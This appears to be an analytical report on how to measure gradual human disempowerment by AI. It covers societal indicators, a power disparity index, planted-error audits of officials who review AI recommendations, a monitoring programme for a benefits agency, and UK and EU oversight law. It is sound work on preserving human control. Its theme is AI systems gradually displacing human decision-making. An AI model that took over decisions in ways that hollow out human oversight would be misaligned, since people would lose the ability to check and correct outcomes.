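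On November 29, The News International reported that DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, had called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. This seems to contradict the October report. Conditions may have changed between the two reports, or Kavukcuoglu may have been thinking of the four Gemini 4 models that Google released between mid-October and mid-November.

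Both statements could also be true of the same period. Suppose research problems get harder each year, so that progress would have slowed by 20% without AI, and AI makes up the difference. A comparison with the earlier trend would then show no acceleration, even though AI had prevented a slowdown. METR's estimate for Anthropic could be too low for the same reason. To find out, a laboratory could randomly assign some teams to work without AI for a few months, but those teams would work more slowly while its competitors kept using AI.

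## Proposals for monitoring gradual disempowerment and their feasibility

Researchers could compare teams that work with and without AI, but nobody can run that trial on a whole society. Most proposals for monitoring gradual disempowerment instead use indicators that a government or research group could publish every year, like unemployment figures.

### Indicators for the economy, culture and the state

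Kulveit and colleagues propose separate indicators for the economy, culture and politics. For the economy, they would track AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. For culture, they would track how much widely consumed content comes mainly from AI, and how common close relationships between people and AI systems become. Their political indicators include the complexity of legislation, the role of AI in courts, policymaking and security forces, and how far democratic mechanisms such as voting still influence outcomes.

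AI's share of GDP is probably the easiest of these to estimate, and AI GDP is a first attempt, but this share measures only AI's presence in the economy. The fraction of decisions that AI mainly makes would come closer to measuring control, but estimating it would require defining "mainly" and deciding how to count choices that people make from an AI's shortlist.

Unsupervised spending is also hard to interpret. A household might let an AI assistant spend up to £100 a week on groceries, while a company's AI might sign a ten-year contract for computing. Nobody approves either purchase, but the household can cancel next week's order and the company is committed for a decade. The indicator would measure control better if it also recorded how long people have to reverse each purchase.

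The complexity of legislation is meant to roughly indicate whether people can still understand the law. Tax codes were hard to understand long before AI, so a rise in complexity would not show that AI was responsible. A more direct test would be to give legislators a sample of new laws every year and ask them how each law applies to ten concrete cases, first without AI and then with it. If their average score with AI stayed at 9 out of 10 while their score without it fell from 7 to 3, they would increasingly depend on AI to understand their own laws.

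Some signs of healthy democracy could become misleading. Officials often treat a long, well-argued public comment as evidence that its writer cares about the subject. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) points out that length and careful argument stop being evidence of this once AI writes most comments, even if a real and eligible person submits every one. An indicator that counted comments would then show participation rising while officials learned less about what the public wanted.

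### The AI Power Disparity Index

*The AI Power Disparity Index* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2025) proposes an index of how power is shifting among universities, civil society, technology companies and governments. It uses the political scientist Robert Dahl's account of power, in which one party has power over another to the extent that it can get the other to do something the other would not otherwise do.

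For each pair of groups, the index would describe one group's resources, the means by which it uses them, which of the other group's actions it can affect, how strongly, and what each side gives up by exerting the influence or complying with it. For example, a technology company can use its money and computing power (resources) to fund research at a university (means) and so influence what the university studies. If the funding raises the probability that a department studies a given topic from 20% to 35%, the strength of the influence is 15 percentage points. This is a causal effect, so measuring it requires estimating what the department would have studied without the money.

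Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues recommend choosing the indicators by the Delphi method. Experts from all four groups answer questions anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and answer again, until their answers stop changing. Anonymity matters more than usual because some of the experts will have power over others. The published index would include a power profile for each group, a set of scores for each pair of groups and a written report. The team has not yet calculated any values.

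Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues hope regulators will use the index as competition authorities use the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of firms' market shares. Four firms with 25% each score 2,500, while one firm with 70% and three with 10% each score 5,200. However, money, legal authority and public attention have no common unit as market shares do. Kim and colleagues themselves warn against reducing power to a single number. They also concede some indicators will be crude, such as counting a company's press releases to measure its influence on the political agenda.

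The index would be useful for detecting a shift of power from governments to technology companies. It is less suited to detecting gradual disempowerment, because it leaves out the power of AI systems. If all four groups handed decisions to AI at the same pace, the disparities between them might not change. The index also covers only power that somebody exercises, so it would miss the loss of a veto that nobody had yet needed to use.

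### Ecosystem monitoring and a public dashboard

AI safety researchers have also proposed tools for monitoring the AI ecosystem of models, chips, data and agents. Developers could share figures on how people use their models. Watermarks could show which files AI produced, and similar marks inside a model could show which earlier model it came from. AI agents could carry verifiable identities when they use websites, and their operators could keep logs for investigators to read after an incident.

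Agent identities and watermarks would improve the data behind several indicators. If every AI agent that bought something had a verifiable identity, banks could count what agents spend, so estimates would not have to rely on company surveys. Watermarks would make estimates of the amount of AI text more accurate by reducing detector errors, although people can remove the watermarks. But even with better records, researchers would not know what would have happened without AI. Researchers also want to measure how much meaningful control operators have over a system, but there is no agreed method yet.

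The website *Tracking AI Influence* gathers indicators of AI's influence on economic, cultural and social systems, along with related news. It presents AI's growing role and people's declining influence as parts of one process. They may often be, but either can happen without the other. A better translation program gives AI a larger role without necessarily reducing anyone's control, and people can lose influence to a government that uses no AI. A site like this is most useful if it keeps the same definitions for many years, because a change in definitions can look like a trend.

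### Why adoption is a poor guide

The main objection to these proposals is that adoption figures do not distinguish between uses of AI that empower people and uses that disempower them. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* gives the example of programmers who have AI write all their code. They might be losing control of their software or building more of what they want than ever before. Kulveit and colleagues list the same distinction among their open research questions. People can also lose a lot of control where adoption is low, as in a hospital that uses AI only to decide which patients see a specialist.

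The forum post suggests adding other evidence to adoption figures, such as interviews with people who use AI in a particular job. *CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2026) describes how to turn such interviews into measurements. In its example, teachers and school leaders worry about over-reliance on a chatbot. The evaluators define over-reliance as teachers and students deferring to the chatbot instead of using their own judgment, then look for signs of it in their behaviour, such as checking the chatbot's material less carefully over time. Watching behaviour is important because people are poor judges of their own influence, as the coin-flip trial showed.

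Another remedy is to test whether people can predict what a system will do. The UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, similarly suggests considering whether reviewers can predict how a system's outputs will change if its inputs change (*Guidance on AI and data protection*, 2023). For example, an official could read a benefit claim, learn that the AI recommended approval, and guess whether it would still do so if the claimant had £2,000 more in savings. The test should include equal numbers of cases where the recommendation changes and where it doesn't. Otherwise, someone who always guessed "no change" could score highly.

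Good predictions are useful evidence of understanding, but neither good nor poor predictions prove whether people have control. A commuter may know exactly when the train will be late and be unable to do anything about it, while a chess player can't predict a much stronger program's moves but is still free to ignore them.

### Planted errors and institutions that fail to act

Planted errors can show whether people really check what they approve. The ICO's audit toolkit, *Human review*, lists this method as an option called "mystery shopping", in which reviewers receive deliberately misleading information. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts such tests with checklists, which might cover whether staff have had training and whether the system has a stop button. A checklist costs little, but an office could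 satisfy all of its items without catching any errors.

The test needs correct recommendations as well as wrong ones. Suppose an auditor gives every official 50 of each. One official overrides 40 of the wrong recommendations and 3 of the correct ones. Another overrides 15 of each. The second official has caught 30% of the errors but has also overridden 30% of the correct recommendations, and so shows no sign of telling good advice from bad.

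Planted errors must also be rare, because people look harder when they expect to find something. If the AI is usually wrong once in 100 cases and the auditor raises this to once in 10, the test will measure unusually close attention. With one planted error in every 200 cases, an official who handles ten cases a day would meet about one a month. That is too few to judge one official quickly, but an office of 50 would produce about 50 results a month.

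Such tests can still miss the institutional failures that the reply to the forum post warned about, such as slow responses and fear of liability. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that look like human control without providing it. It recommends checking whether reviewers have enough time, evidence, authority and protection from their employer, and whether they were able to change outcomes. Too little time can be enough to make oversight fictional. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites reports of officers approving the outputs of AI-assisted military targeting systems after as little as 20 seconds, which they spent mainly confirming one demographic characteristic of the target.

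Auditors can partly close this gap by tracking each planted error after somebody flags it. If officials catch 45 of 50 errors (90%) but managers correct only 20 in time, the organisation has stopped only 40%. Fear of liability is harder to test, because a planted error harms nobody and exposes the agency to no lawsuits. Investigators would instead need records of real failures that show when staff first reported the problem, who decided what to do and how long it took.

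### How the measures compare

The two tables compare these tests with the measures from earlier sections. The ratings in the second are rough judgments.

| Measure | What it detects | Data needed | Who holds the data | Comparison world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | How much AI people use | Usage, spending, samples of text | AI companies, statistics offices | None |
| Variance share | How far AI use explains differences between cases | Outcomes of cases with and without AI | Employers, agencies | The average case |
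| Causal effect | What would change without the AI | A trial or natural experiment | Whoever uses the AI | No AI, an older model or a person |
| Shapley value | A division of the joint effect | Results for every combination of contributors | Usually nobody | All those combinations |
| Information measures | How well the AI's advice predicts decisions | Logs of advice and decisions | Whoever uses the AI | Usually none |
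| Performative power | How much a firm could change behaviour | Experiments on a platform | The platform, sometimes outsiders | The present algorithm |
| Decision power | Who could change a result | Voting rules, access rights, tests of understanding | The institution | Other choices the same people could make |
| Planted errors | Whether reviewers catch mistakes | Test cases with known answers | The institution or its auditor | A correct decision |

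| Measure | Cost | How easy to game | Would it move early enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | Low | Easy, by relabelling AI use | Yes, but it also moves when people lose nothing |
| Variance share | Low | Easy, by choosing the cases | No, it falls as use becomes universal |
| Causal effect | High | Hard if outsiders run the trial | Yes, if trials start before people depend on the AI |
| Shapley value | Very high | Easy, by changing the list of contributors | Slowly |
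| Information measures | Low | Easy, by overriding at random | Perhaps, but better AI can look the same |
| Performative power | High | Moderately hard | Yes, it can show a capacity before anyone uses it |
| Decision power | Low for written rules, high for habits | Easy, by giving people powerless seats | Only if the tests cover habits as well as rules |
| Planted errors | Moderate | Moderately hard if unannounced | Yes, for the tasks tested |

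Most of the cheap measures are easy to game, and none of them shows what would happen without AI. They could still help an auditor choose where to run an expensive trial. For example, if AI use rose suddenly while staff spent less time on each case, the auditor would have good reason to plant some errors to see whether staff catch them.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people might not notice small losses of control until they have already given up their authority, and suggests that long-term studies could detect the trend sooner. Such studies need a baseline for comparison, so measurements taken before an institution depends on AI are especially valuable.

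### The missing comparison

Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that human influence over a society has no external reference point comparable to the known healthy value for a patient's temperature. No large modern society is likely to remain without AI for long, and one that did would probably differ in other ways, such as being poorer or more isolated.

Even within one organisation, the no-AI baseline changes as people adapt. METR found in early 2025 that experienced software developers took about 20% longer to finish tasks with AI tools than without them. It began a larger trial that August, but couldn't reliably measure how much the effect had changed because developers were reluctant to work without AI.

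Suppose an office of ten officials correctly decided 60 benefit claims a day before it had AI. Some years later, it decides 100 a day with AI, but only 30 if the AI is switched off. The AI's effect is 40 claims a day compared with the past, and 70 compared with what the office can now do without it. The difference of 30 measures how much the office's own capacity has shrunk.

Part of that loss may come from harder rules, since lawmakers might write more complicated benefit rules because they know AI can apply them. To separate this effect from lost skill, the office could have its staff decide some old claims under the old rules without AI. If they decided 50 a day, lost skill would account for 10 of the 30 missing claims and harder rules for the other 20. The office could restore the skill through training, but it would need lawmakers to simplify the rules.

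### Feedback between sectors

Losses of human influence in one part of society can cause losses in another. Companies that make money from AI might spend more on lobbying, and governments might then write rules that make it easier to replace workers with AI. Kulveit and colleagues therefore want indicators of how changes in one sector affect the others.

A small invented model shows what separate studies would miss. Imagine a scale of human influence on which AI directly costs people 2 points in the economy and 2 points in politics. Each point lost in one also causes a further loss of *f* points in the other. If E is the total loss in the economy and P the total loss in politics, then

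E = 2 + *f*P and P = 2 + *f*E

which gives E = P = 2 / (1 − *f*). With *f* = 0.5, the total loss is 4 points in each sector, though a study that held the other sector fixed would find only 2. With *f* = 0.8 the loss is 10 points, and with *f* = 0.9 it is 20. If *f* reached 1, each loss would cause another of the same size until something outside the model stopped it.

This is a simple version of the tipping points that Kulveit and colleagues want to find. Near a tipping point, a small error in *f* changes the forecast a lot, and nobody has measured anything like *f* for a real society. Separate indicators for each sector are still useful, but their sum could greatly understate the total change.

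### Access, privacy and targets

AI companies hold most of the usage data. A company has little reason to publish a figure suggesting that its customers are losing control, and outsiders can't easily check the figures it does publish.

Giving outsiders more access would create privacy problems, because the most useful data cover the same people over months or years. Suppose 20% of users hand over important decisions to a chatbot in any given month. They could be the same people every month, or everyone could do it occasionally. Only the first pattern suggests lasting dependence, and monthly totals don't show which one is occurring. Sharma and colleagues found that moderate signs of vulnerability had reached about 4% of user-rated conversations by November 2025, but that figure also doesn't show whether the same people were involved each month.

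Linking each person's records would answer the question, but it would also create a detailed history of their worries and decisions. Asking volunteers to share their records would be safer, although people who hide their AI use would be unlikely to take part.

People change their behaviour to improve a figure once it affects them. If a regulator required officials to override at least 5% of AI recommendations, officials could meet the target by overriding them at random, which would make their decisions worse. A parliament judged on the length of its laws could pass shorter ones and leave the detail to regulations drafted by AI. Unannounced tests with known answers are harder to manipulate, because the simplest way for officials to do well is to catch the errors.

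### A programme for benefit decisions

Many of these obstacles are smaller in a single domain. Suppose a benefits agency has 50 officials who decide 10,000 claims a month, and an AI recommends approval or refusal for each claim. The agency could combine four kinds of evidence.

**Random withholding.** In 5% of claims, chosen at random, the software would hide the AI's recommendation until the official had recorded a decision. The official would then see the recommendation and could change the decision before it took effect, so claimants would still get any benefit the advice brings. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends getting an independent judgment first to prevent rubber-stamping, and cites a study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer.

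Suppose officials agree with the AI in 95% of ordinary claims, but their first decisions match the hidden recommendation in only 80% of the 500 withheld claims. Seeing the advice then raises agreement by 15 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3.5. Senior officials could decide a sample of both kinds of claim again, without seeing the earlier results, to test whether the advice also improves decisions. This part of the programme would miss slower effects, because officials who have read thousands of recommendations may have learned to decide claims the way the AI does, even when they can't see its advice.

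The ICO's toolkit asks organisations to record each time a reviewer overrides the AI, and why. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* proposes that reviewers also give reasons when they agree with the AI, and that auditors check a sample of those cases. The log should include the time spent and any evidence the reviewer obtained independently, such as an interview with the claimant. The ICO's 2023 guidance warns that a review may not be meaningful if the reviewer can use only the same data as the AI.

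Appeal outcomes would help the agency interpret a fall in overrides. If claimants win no more appeals than before, the AI has probably improved, but if they start winning more appeals against decisions where the official agreed with the AI, officials are probably checking less carefully.

**Planted errors**

Each month, the agency's auditors would mix 50 wrong recommendations and 50 correct ones into the officials' work. They would use invented claims or old ones that the agency had already settled, so nobody's income would depend on the test. The auditors would check whether officials can recognise the bad advice, then follow each flagged error to see whether managers act on it.

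**Weeks without AI.** Twice a year, one randomly chosen office would work for a week with all its AI systems switched off and extra staff on call to prevent delays. Withholding one recommendation shows how the advice affects a decision, whereas a week without AI shows whether the office can function without it. The agency's bargaining power depends on this, because an agency that could return to manual work for a few months could refuse if the supplier tripled its price or changed how the system treats disabled claimants. The ICO's toolkit already suggests having a manual model available in case the system fails.

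The monitoring would take a modest amount of the officials' time. If a withheld claim takes an extra 20 minutes and a test claim takes as long as a real one, the first three parts would use about 250 of the officials' 7,500 working hours a month, or 3%. The weeks without AI would add less than 1% over a year. Auditors and software would be an added cost, and Schwartz and colleagues caution that a single team may not be able to sustain this kind of evaluation. Several agencies could share the test cases and the specialists.

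### Who could require it

In the UK, the strongest legal basis for monitoring is data-protection law. Special safeguards apply to decisions that significantly affect someone, such as refusing them benefits, if the decision is "based solely on automated processing". The ICO's draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), explains that this means a decision with no meaningful human involvement. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the draft requires human involvement to be meaningful in every decision, so occasional spot checks are not enough, and tells organisations to keep clear records of that involvement.

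A decision can be effectively automated even when an official approves it. The ICO's 2023 guidance states that if reviewers routinely agree with a system and can't show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs, the law may treat their decisions as solely automated. *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO's study of recruitment, describes how a hiring manager might weigh a successful candidate's answers but reject another candidate with a click because of a low automated score. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

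An agency that wants to show that its officials really make the decisions would therefore have good reason to keep the logs and run the planted-error tests. The ICO can also carry out compulsory audits under section 146 of the Data Protection Act 2018, as its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Data Protection Audit Report* template explains. The ICO probably could not order random withholding or a week without AI, because these tests measure the agency's dependence more than its compliance with data-protection law. The minister responsible for the agency could order both.

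The law also leaves out some kinds of dependence. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* notes that the draft does not cover systems that only apply rules people have set. Software that stops a payment whenever savings pass a fixed limit might therefore fall outside the guidance, even if nobody at the agency could still do the calculation by hand.

The European Union's AI Act treats AI systems used to decide eligibility for essential public benefits as high-risk. Article 14 requires the people who oversee these systems to be able to understand their limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on them too much, override their outputs and stop them. Under an amendment described in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026), these duties will not apply until December 2027.

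Planted errors would be a natural way to test compliance with Article 14, but the article does not specify any test. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant. They suggest starting with a checklist and moving to experiments where the checklist's results are unclear. For benefit decisions, it would be safer to require some planted errors from the start, because a checklist can give a clear but wrong result.

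Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues observe that existing laws and frameworks are better at requiring records for individual high-risk uses than at assessing the combined effect of those uses on institutions. Even if a law required every benefits agency to test its officials by having them work for a week without AI, nobody would have to assess what would happen if all the agencies used the same model. Each agency might get through its test week by borrowing staff from the others, which would be impossible if the model failed everywhere at once.
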